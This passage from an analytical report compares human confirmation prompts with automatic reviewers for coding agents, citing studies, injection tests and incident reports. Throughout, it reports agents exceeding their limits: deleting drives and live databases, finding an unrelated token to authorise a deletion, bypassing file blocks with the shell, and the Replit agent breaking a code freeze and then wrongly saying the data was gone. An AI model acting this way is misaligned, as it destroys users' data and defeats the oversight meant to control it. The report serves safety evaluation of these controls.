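| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Never reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The classifier never reviewed the 51 edits because auto mode allows changes to files inside the project. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. In artifact cleanup, where this happened most, the miss rate was 92.9%. Agents may use this workaround less often in real projects, where the tools usually work.

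Most of the gap between this test and Anthropic's comes from the choice of tasks. The unreviewed edits account for only a small part of it, raising the miss rate from about 70% to 81%. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so it couldn't tell them apart.

A newer experiment helps explain why. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted an action as out of scope if it touched anything the benchmark's answer key did not allow.

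| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions reviewed | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Let through | 13 (54%) | 78 (93%) | 28 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Tasks that ended with an out-of-scope change | 13 | 54 | 24 |
| Miss rate after the user stated the limits | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |

Claude Code's 54% miss rate should be compared with the earlier 70.3%, because Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached a reviewer. The lower rate doesn't establish that auto mode improved, because there were only 24 such actions, and when the researchers resubmitted them, auto mode missed 10 one time and 16 another.

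The table is also a poor ranking of the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions and the researchers made Codex request approval for changes inside its sandbox, which it normally makes without review. But the table does show that Codex ended more tasks with an out-of-scope change partly because its reviewer missed a larger share of such actions and partly because its agent attempted more than three times as many as Claude Code's.

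Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale artifacts for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own artifacts, but the request didn't mention ownership, and the reviewer let the agent delete someone else's. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

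Stating the limits sharply reduced miss rates in all three products and also reduced false alarms. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching Codex's reviewer to a more powerful model did not reduce its misses, which rose from 77 of 84 actions to 82.

In some of the remaining misses, a reviewer noticed the lack of permission and approved the action anyway. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. OpenAI's policy allows some medium-risk actions, so these approvals partly reflect how much harm the company chose to tolerate.

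Neither research team tested people on these tasks, so the 81% can't be compared with a human figure. A developer who asks an agent to clear out old artifacts knows whose artifacts they meant, even if they never wrote it down. An attentive user might therefore do much better than the automatic reviewer, though this knowledge doesn't help a user who approves without reading. A paid tester in a stranger's codebase would lack the same information as the reviewer.

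### Deliberate attacks

In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack could have led to the theft of sensitive data, fraud or the capture of a password.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | With automatic reviewer | In bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
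| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Almost every attack on Claude failed even in bypass mode, so this test could show very little about what auto mode adds. The Codex figures are more informative about reviewers, since Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate by about 70%.

Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, before OpenAI's newer Auto-review. Both products used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which should have favoured Codex if it favoured either product. The 720 attempts were repetitions of 72 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be consistent with auto mode failing in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

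Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly with synthetic attacks covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried more attacks, which Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic.

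Yang and colleagues provide a little of the independent confirmation that Willison wanted. They gave each product 244 combinations of a task and an injected instruction from AgentDojo, a public benchmark released in 2024. The injections caused none of the out-of-scope actions they recorded, which all came from the ordinary cleanup tasks. That agrees with Trajectory Labs' finding that current Claude models rarely follow injected instructions. But real attackers can adapt to a reviewer's decisions, and the researchers did not test that.

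In their injection tasks, auto mode also blocked about 12% of the authorised actions it reviewed, much higher than the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic gave at launch. The rate for Codex's reviewer was 0.7%.

### How often agents overstep

The harm a reviewer lets through depends on both the reviewer's miss rate and how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured attempts with Overeager-Gen, a benchmark of 500 harmless requests with opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds rubbish, project files and the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

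The products were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands. Across about 7,500 runs, the share that included an overeager action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. Stating the limits helped here too. On a smaller set of 76 tasks, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 took an overeager action in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what the user allowed, and in 15.8% when it didn't.

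Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its habit of asking before it continues, but they had switched off interactive confirmation. They also ran Claude Code in bypass mode. The benchmark therefore compares the products without their permission systems, so it isn't good evidence for confirmation prompts and doesn't show how Manual mode compares with auto mode.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by much of the same team, describes a second benchmark in which the ranking also changed. The table shows the share of runs with an overeager action when every product used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

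| Product | Overeager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest. SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves extra files behind or removes any, even when the user might not mind, and it concentrates on scenarios that have already made a product behave overeagerly. Its rates therefore measure how often researchers can elicit overeager behaviour, not how often users encounter it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports still higher rates on deliberately vague instructions, with Claude Code, Codex and another agent crossing at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. None of these rates measures how many dangerous actions an agent attempts in a normal week.

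### How many extra attempts would cancel the gain

The number of dangerous actions that get through is

attempts × miss rate.

Moving from prompts to an automatic reviewer therefore leaves the number unchanged when attempts grow by a factor of

human miss rate ÷ reviewer's miss rate.

With the results of the 1,053-person study, this ratio is 86.4 ÷ 11, or about 7.85. If an agent attempted ten dangerous actions a year (an invented number), the testers would let through between eight and nine and auto mode about one. Auto mode would let through more than the testers only if the agent attempted more than 78 a year under auto mode.

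The margin almost disappears if auto mode misses 81%, as it did on the ambiguous tasks. A 7% rise in attempts would then cancel the gain (86.4 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.07). But this calculation compares people's miss rate on plainly dangerous commands with auto mode's miss rate on ambiguous ones. It holds only if people also miss 86.4% of the ambiguous ones, which nobody has tested.

The next table repeats the calculation for other miss rates, including two from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). People in that experiment made decisions about an agent's office tasks. A number below 1 means that the reviewer would let more through even if attempts did not rise.

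| Human miss rate | Reviewer misses 11% | Reviewer misses 17% | Reviewer misses 54% | Reviewer misses 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (testers after 50 prompts) | 8.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 86.4% (all testers) | 7.85 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| 55% (ordinary prompt, office tasks) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 24% (most informative prompt, office tasks) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Most of these pairs mix results from different tests, so the table shows how much the answer depends on the two miss rates and doesn't estimate real harm. It also treats every dangerous action as equally serious.

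Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. This figure can't be compared with 7.85 because the two measure different things. A job that takes 90 actions takes 90 whether the agent stops ten times or never, so stopping less gives the agent no more chances to do damage during that job. Attempts rise if developers give the agent more jobs, larger jobs or riskier ones.

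The reported 25% increase in pull requests is a slightly better guide, even though developers chose auto mode themselves. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, auto mode would still let through 84% fewer dangerous actions than the testers did if it missed 11% of them, but 17% more if it missed 81%.

The number of attempts per job can also change. In Manual mode, a user who refuses a command can correct the agent's plan, which may prevent later mistakes. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually looks for another way to finish, and each new way gives the reviewer another chance to miss something. To settle the question, a vendor would have to randomly assign users to the two modes and count dangerous attempts per person per week, which none of these experiments did.

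### Careful approval

There is strong evidence that auto mode beats inattentive approval for plainly dangerous commands. It is unclear whether it also beats a careful user, because none of these experiments compared an automatic reviewer with developers who were checking commands closely in projects they knew.

People can do much better than the 1,053 testers did. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file containing the full invoice data.

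| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the miss rate, though the difference between the log and the arranged version could be due to chance. At the pace volunteers kept with the most informative version, a developer who answers 50 prompts in a session would spend about 28 minutes on them, twice as long as with short descriptions. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions and so had little time to tire. Half the requests they saw were dangerous, a higher share than any ordinary user sees.

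Most coding agents show less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual prompt is a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge by. Part of the human miss rate therefore comes from how vendors design prompts, and they could reduce that rate without removing any prompts.

### Rarer prompts

A vendor could also keep asking the user, but less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

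| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model could only allow an action or refer it to the person, and it referred all seven. People then approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The gap of almost six points seems to favor per-action approval, but people made the final decision in both groups, and the difference could easily be chance. Seeing ten prompts instead of 18 did not make people noticeably more careful, although an 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter.

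The group that set its own rules did worst. For each of four kinds of action, participants could let the assistant act, have it ask first, or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so this comparison is weaker than the other one. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport.

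Yan's automated arrangement resembles the option in VS Code that asks the user about any action its model doesn't approve. Claude Code usually blocks the action instead. In the 1,053-person study, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If auto mode had asked them about those commands, and they had answered as they did in the study, the combined system would have stopped only 137. People would probably take a rare warning more seriously than one routine prompt among many, but Yan's results suggest that rarity alone may not be enough to make them heed it.

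*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies the same problem in a simulation where each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy in the simulation depends on how quickly fatigue sets in, which the researchers had to assume. They conclude that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

### A strict sandbox

A sandbox that blocks every upload works no matter how many times an agent tries, so the calculation that makes reviewers look risky over long sessions doesn't apply to it.

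A sandbox that lets the agent edit project files would still have allowed all 51 unreviewed edits on the ambiguous tasks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

Miss rates still matter for actions that have to leave the sandbox. The human miss rate applies if the user decides on them, and the automatic reviewer's applies if a model does.

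## What incident reports show, and how vendors responded

Incident reports describe damage to real files and databases, whereas experiments use planted commands and invented tasks. The reports are usually in the words of the person who lost the data, and a few contain enough detail to work out whether a permission prompt would have helped.

### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues (public bug reports) and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The count excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

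Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a method of attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports themselves, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work by hand.

A report could have more than one cause:

| Cause | Reports | Share of all 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the software around the model, such as a filter that missed a dangerous command | 218 | 75% |
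| Mistake by the model | 168 | 58% |
| User review | 105 | 36% |
| User review: actions approved automatically | 80 | 28% |
| User review: prompts that told the user too little | 31 | 11% |

The last two rows add up to 111, so six reports involved both problems.

In the 31 cases, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files, so more prompts of the same kind would have helped little. In the other 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and a prompt could have helped if they had read it. If they had caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 13.6%, prompts would have stopped about 11 of these cases. People protecting their own files may catch more than the testers did.

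Software failures were about twice as common as problems with user review. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a restriction by using the shell. For example, if the built-in tool for reading files blocked a file, the agent could print it with `cat`. In 41 reports, the sandbox blocked tests or builds, and repeated offers to run the blocked commands outside it pushed users to switch it off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

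Among the incidents and exploits where the researchers could tell whether the losses were recoverable, 40% of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took a lot of work to repair, and 31% were easy to undo.

### Why the counts give no accident rate

Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and GitHub Copilot for 28, but these counts can't be converted into accident rates because nobody has a count of the tasks each agent carried out. Claude Code might be more dangerous, but it might also have more users who let agents run commands, or more users who report problems on GitHub, where the researchers found most of their cases.

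The 80 cases of automatic approval have the same problem. Whether they are many or few depends on how much work agents did without approval:

| Share of all work done with automatic approval (invented) | Reports per unit of work, compared with other work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

The same count could therefore make automatic approval look much more dangerous or much safer than other arrangements. Anthropic's figure that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode isn't enough to tell which, because it covers one product in mid-2026 and counts sessions rather than the amount of work done.

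Public reports also favour accidents that people notice and want to talk about, so a wiped drive is more likely to be reported than a stolen password, which may go undiscovered. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell, the affected user never learned of the harm, and the report came from a security researcher.

Prevented accidents rarely become public unless a vendor wants to advertise them, so the public record consists mostly of failures, apart from the successes vendors choose to publish. Anthropic described three accidents that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.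 In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to take a role with full control of the cloud account.

### Would a prompt have stopped the deletion?

In four well-documented cases, each involving a different product, the answer ranges from almost certainly to no.

In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every file belonging to the user on a Linux system running under Windows. He lost weeks or months of work and recovered nothing. According to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, Wolak had not turned off confirmation prompts. He approved the command, but Claude Code had failed to detect that it would expand into something far more destructive. The debug logs recorded the command's output but not the command itself, which makes it harder to judge how alarming the prompt looked.

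A month later, Google's Antigravity erased the entire drive of a photographer in Greece who was building a tool for sorting pictures. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the photographer, identified as Tassos M, was using Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. The agent was trying to clear a cache deep inside the project folder. The path contained spaces but was missing its quotation marks, so Windows read only the first part, `D:\`. The command also included an option that turns off Windows' own confirmation prompt.

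Whether a prompt would have helped depends on what it showed. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command that ran as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which a careful user might have recognised as a request to delete the drive. If the prompt had shown the full path instead, the command would have looked like routine tidying, and Tassos, who knew only a little web programming, could hardly have been expected to notice that the quotation marks were missing. Confining the agent to the project folder would have prevented the deletion in either case. Recovery software failed, but Tassos had copies of most of the files on another drive.

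In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Lemkin's instruction was text for the model to follow, and no separate control enforced it. A confirmation prompt would most likely have saved the database, since someone who had just forbidden all changes would presumably have refused a request to delete live records. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback and it worked.

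The fourth case is the best known and the hardest to classify. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing routine work on a test version of the service when it found that a password or key didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token (a digital key) that would allow the deletion, and found one in an unrelated file.

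Crane doesn't name the permission mode or mention a prompt from Cursor. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News said Crane had written elsewhere that the agent was in plan mode, which should have kept it from changing anything, but the commenter didn't believe this. A prompt would have shown a web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits. A careful reader would have had good reason to refuse, since nobody had asked for a deletion. But the string didn't show that the volume also held the live data, so a user who trusted the agent's plan might have approved the request.

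Several other safeguards failed before a confirmation prompt could have helped. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its setup process made it too easy to choose the broadest access. Railway's website let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

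Railway also kept backups elsewhere, but Crane believed that the recent ones had gone too and restored a three-month-old copy. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday without their booking records.

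The agent's written "confession" is poor evidence of why it acted, because the model produced it after the event in answer to an accusing question. Crane and some of the press nevertheless treated it as an explanation of what went wrong. The command, the token and the missing delay are better evidence, and Railway confirms all three.

Adversa AI sells software for controlling agents, which gives it a reason to stress failures that prompts can't prevent. It estimates that disabled guardrails explain "maybe half" of the nine incidents on its list, but it marks the guardrails as off in only two of them in its table.

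### What the vendors changed

If bad publicity makes vendors choose cautious defaults again, they would be likely to restore confirmation prompts or limit what an agent can access after a widely reported accident. The table adds two incidents from December 2025 to the four above.

| Incident | Known response | Default permission mode |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, a planning-only mode | No known change |
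| Claude Code, October 2025 | Anthropic labelled the report a security bug | No known change |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Google released a stricter Secure Mode within two weeks | No clear change |
| Cursor's Plan Mode, December 2025 | Cursor acknowledged a critical bug | No known change |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon required a colleague's review of every production change | Tighter for Amazon's own engineers |
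| Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours | Cursor moved new users to Auto-review, with no stated link |

Most of the companies took some action, but they seldom brought back confirmation prompts. Replit's changes keep the agent away from live data or make its mistakes easier to reverse. The newsletter *it took 9 seconds three months of data gone* calls these changes structural fixes. The planning-only mode is optional.

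Amazon came closest to restoring human approval. Its internal coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted and rebuilt a production environment, which took down a cost-reporting service for about 13 hours in one region of China. Kiro normally needed two people's approval for such changes, but it had inherited the wider permissions of the engineer using it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called AI's involvement a coincidence, but it then made peer review mandatory.

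Replit, Amazon and Railway all ran the service that failed, so they would have faced angry customers even if another company had made the agent. Anthropic and Cursor lost no data of their own. This fits the prediction that a vendor tightens its safeguards when it bears more of the harm, though the sample is only six incidents, chosen because they were well known.

Google is a partial exception, because it acted within two weeks even though the loss was a user's. Its Secure Mode stops terminal commands from running automatically and keeps the agent inside its workspace. Users could still choose looser settings, and when those who had chosen "Always Proceed" kept getting confirmation prompts in early 2026, Google treated the prompts as a fault rather than a precaution added after the accident.

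Google later added a terminal sandbox to Antigravity, at first only for Macs and off by default. DeepakNess, in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, welcomed it as badly needed, then turned it off because it kept prompting for the same command to change a folder's ownership. A vendor can add a sensible control after an accident and still lose the benefit if it interrupts people too often.

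Google did add some prompts later. According to a reply in the forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, from June 2026 Antigravity's strict mode asked before the agent opened certain sensitive folders. In version 1.1.0 of Antigravity's command-line tool, Google also made the tool pause by default before writing files and show each change for approval. The release note gives no reason for this change and doesn't mention an accident. In *CRITICAL BUG*, another user reported that Antigravity had wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop in July 2026. If the report is accurate, the earlier changes had not ended this kind of loss.

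Cursor did the opposite of what the publicity theory predicts. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but four weeks after the deletion, Cursor stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users, and a week after that it launched Auto-review. Cursor didn't connect either step with PocketOS. Auto-review might have caught the command, unless an allow rule or the sandbox let it through. So if the accident influenced Cursor at all, it led the company to change the reviewer rather than ask users more questions. Leib writes that Cursor uses new guardrails because of the incident, but the guardrails described in the article are Railway's.

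Earlier replies on Cursor's forum had left the precautions to users. In August 2025, fegome90-cmd reported losing personal files in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*. The advice in response was to run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict it to a list of permitted commands, or turn off automatic running. In another thread, *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user who had lost hours of work recalled once writing "Do not run destructive commands" in a settings box that had since disappeared.

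Accidents did not slow Anthropic's move to auto mode either. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. It had mistaken a Windows junction, which links to another location, for an ordinary folder. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* called the case a terrifying warning. Anthropic still extended the auto mode default that autumn. On 4 November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and the professor recovered them only because Dropbox had kept older versions. Neither loss is evidence for or against auto mode unless the mode was on at the time.

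Crane instead wanted destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message. Several commenters on Hacker News pointed out that an ordinary confirmation in Railway's API would be useless because the agent would simply answer yes. Railway chose a delay, which protects customers even if no one is paying attention.

The 290-report study proposes a similar system, YoloFS, for files on the user's own computer. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes waited for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and with fewer interruptions.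 YoloFS could have saved Wolak's files and Tassos's drive, but not PocketOS's data, which was on Railway's servers.

The Windows precedent is more similar to the coding agent accidents than it first appears. Microsoft restored a prompt within days of public criticism, but critics had asked for only one rare prompt in one place. After the agent accidents, companies mostly responded with repairs, recovery tools and stricter options. Bad publicity seems to produce safeguards, but it hasn't reversed the broader decline of confirmation prompts.

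### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of harm in real use under two permission modes. It covered Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

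At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary ones. The ranking could even reverse, as these invented numbers show:

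| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode would do worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, which could differ a lot if, for example, a block by the classifier made a session more likely to be flagged. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, and a session contains no harm when the block succeeds.

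The people and tasks may have differed too. Auto mode was still optional, and at its launch Anthropic had advised using it in isolated environments, where an agent has less to damage. It also didn't work with some older models, so the manual group may have included more sessions with weaker models. If people used auto mode for longer jobs, that would bias the comparison the other way, since an agent that works for hours has more chances to do harm per session. Companies that keep their code confidential may have been less willing to share data, so the sample may underrepresent some of the most valuable systems.

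"Manual approval" may not always mean that a person approved the harmful action. Many users had written allow rules, and Anthropic doesn't say how it treated actions that ran under them, so some of the 6.3% could reflect overly broad rules rather than careless answers to prompts.

Using a model to grade the actions could also bias the count in auto mode's favour. At launch, auto mode's classifier mostly erred by treating dangerous actions as authorised. A grading model with the same tendency would mark such actions as requested and leave them out of the count. Anthropic does not report that people checked the grades.

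It gives no sample sizes either. With 100 flagged sessions in each group, the result would be about six against two, which could easily be chance. With 500 in each, it would be about 32 against 12, which would be hard to explain by chance.

The comparison comes from real work and points in the same direction as the 1,053-person experiment, but the experiment is much better evidence because people and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic could strengthen the comparison by having people grade a random sample of all sessions and by including bypass mode, for which it gives no harm figure.
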